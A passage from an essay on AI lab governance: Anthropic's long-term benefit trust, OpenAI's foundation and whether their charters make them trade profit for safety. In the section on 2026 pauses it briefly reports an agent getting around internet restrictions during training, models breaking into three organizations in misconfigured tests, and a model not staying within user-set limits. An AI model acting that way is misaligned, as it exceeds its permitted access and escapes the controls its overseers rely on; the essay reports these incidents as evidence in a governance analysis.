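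The trust also has few other powers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to work through the directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) adds in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust is not public and that the trustees choose their own successors. The trustees have one important advantage over almost everyone else involved, because their share pays them nothing and they can't sell it.

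Before the listing, critics worried mainly about investors' power over the trust. The website AI Lab Watch wrote that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could end it. Under the new rules, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore stop investors from dissolving it.

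The founders are now the greater risk. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralize the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model. thezvi reads the filing the same way. Employees have a separate class of shares that vote on certain matters, distributed mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These employees may care more about the public than the average investor does, but their charities receive less if the share price falls.

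The founders' control will end once most of them have left. The board will then split into three groups elected in different years, which slows a hostile takeover. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from that point, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than for AI safety.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of its public benefit corporation and can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can order extra safeguards or stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own framework would allow the release.

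Under the agreement, the company's directors must consider only its mission when they decide questions of safety and security, and may not weigh the shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this is much stronger than Delaware's duty to balance, but its effect depends heavily on which decisions count as questions of safety. Whether to release a model that may be dangerous clearly does, but the board might treat how fast to build computing capacity as an ordinary business decision, even though it affects how much time there is for testing. Because the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, executives who believe their rivals are careless could also argue that it requires them to hurry.

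OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so attorneys general can act if it neglects its purpose. Anthropic has no such outside enforcer. But the foundation is less independent than Anthropic's trust. Most of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began. The foundation also received about 26 percent of the company's shares, so a safety decision that lowers the share price reduces the foundation's wealth.

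OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, so this structure has not yet had to satisfy public investors. If the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, one person Fortune interviewed would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

### What the pauses of 2026 show about w

In 2026 both companies slowed down in ways that cost them money. The August training pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, described earlier, are examples. OpenAI also paused other work with its most capable models in September, according to the Press Trust of India, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. Anthropic wrote in the August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had recently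 disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

These decisions are strong evidence for the charters only if a company with a w of 0 would have gone ahead, which is doubtful. Suppose a month's delay costs $300 million in lost profits. Owners with $1.25 trillion at stake (OpenAI's reported valuation in December) should accept the delay if it lowers their chance of losing everything by about 1 in 4,200. After an agent has broken into another company's computers, a board could easily believe that a month of repairs would reduce the risk by that much.

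The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence than the other pauses, because OpenAI acted on internal tests rather than in response to an incident. But the tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set, and few businesses would want to buy such a model. Concern about losing customers therefore explains the decision about as well as the charter does. California's 2025 act, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, may also have influenced OpenAI, though the fines of up to $1 million per violation are trivial next to the cost of a delay.

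A company does not need a public benefit charter to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Meta has no such charter, yet ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg said the company had held back its Muse model for those reasons. Google limited access to its Gemini 4 Argon model at first, according to Business Today.

Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model in April fits the charter somewhat better. NPR reports that internal tests had shown the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic released a related model with more safeguards in June and still offers the original only to selected partners. Most victims of a wave of cyberattacks would have had no connection to Anthropic. But Anthropic would have lost customers and faced enormous claims if its model had caused the attacks, so it also had selfish reasons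 to restrict it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by self-interest. The company resisted letting the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. Talks broke down in February, and the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was refusing an important customer, though the refusal may have pleased its employees and some other customers. It had also agreed in November 2024 to supply its models to American defense and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir, a partnership that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University finds hard to reconcile with Anthropic's mission. The case suggests that the people in charge will give up money for a principle, but it doesn't show how much they would spend to make a $2 trillion disaster less severe.

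This evidence also doesn't separate the effect of the charter from the effect of the people running the company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of their views on safety, and they might have behaved the same way at an ordinary company. The best evidence for the structure would be a case in which Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee stopped executives from doing something they wanted to do.

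### Why both companies want everyone to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "pace" development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman agreed. Altman later described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR. Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

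Even a company with a w of 1 might not slow down alone, so this does not prove that w is low. Suppose the month-long safety test in the earlier example, which would lose the company $300 million in profits to a rival, makes a $2 trillion accident less likely by 1 in 10,000. A board that counts all the harm would value the test at $200 million and decline to run it. If every developer delayed by the same month, none would lose profits to the others. The cost to each might be only $50 million, and a w of 0.21 would be enough.

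A selfish company could want the same agreement, though. The leading company would stay ahead while everyone spent less on racing, much as companies in a cartel gain when none of them cuts prices. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, while Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. A preference for collective action is therefore compatible with almost any w. A company would give a much better idea of how much it cares by publishing what it would do at different levels of cooperation and how long a delay it would accept in each case.

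### Whether w can survive competition and shareholders

Supporters can point out that many precautions are cheap compared with the companies' income. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. The two $50 million measures together would cost 0.15 percent of that, so no rival could gain much by skipping them. Competition is a serious obstacle mainly to precautions that require long delays, because a few weeks can matter more than a year's safety budget.

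Public shareholders also have little formal power over Anthropic. They hold at most 49.9 percent of the votes on ordinary matters and cannot replace the trust's directors. In its filing, the company warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). This disclosure makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were not told. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" (NPR).

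Investors can still influence a company without voting. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold stock worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A delay that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost the average employee about $440,000 on paper. Each founder has more than $20 billion of stock. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which leaves them with billions of dollars that depend on the share price. Anthropic may also need to raise more money for the $900 billion of computing and other purchases it has committed to, and investors would provide less if they expected less profit.

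Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the public benefit duty. Anthropic's $1.6 trillion value shows that many investors were still willing to buy, even if the duty lowered the price. They may be content to pay for safety, or they may doubt that the duty will ever cost them much.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the agreement between the founders and the trust helped Anthropic hold back Mythos, but at a time when they felt they were ahead. The real test would come if Anthropic fell behind. Its filing, as thezvi reads it, states that the business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A founder who believes that has a strong reason to vote against a long delay, and might sincerely think the public would be worse off if a less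 careful company won.

Protection from shareholders also helps only if the people it protects make good decisions. Meta's management spent years resisting shareholders who wanted the company to do more about children's safety. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Listening to those shareholders might have made the company more careful.

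Companies can also abandon their charters. Musk's xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Delaware allows a company to state in its certificate that a failure to balance counts as disloyalty, and to require public reports checked by an outsider. A company could also commit to a minimum w, for example by promising to pay for any measure that prevents at least three dollars of expected harm to the public for each dollar it costs. The directors of the $100 billion company would then have to adopt both $50 million measures.
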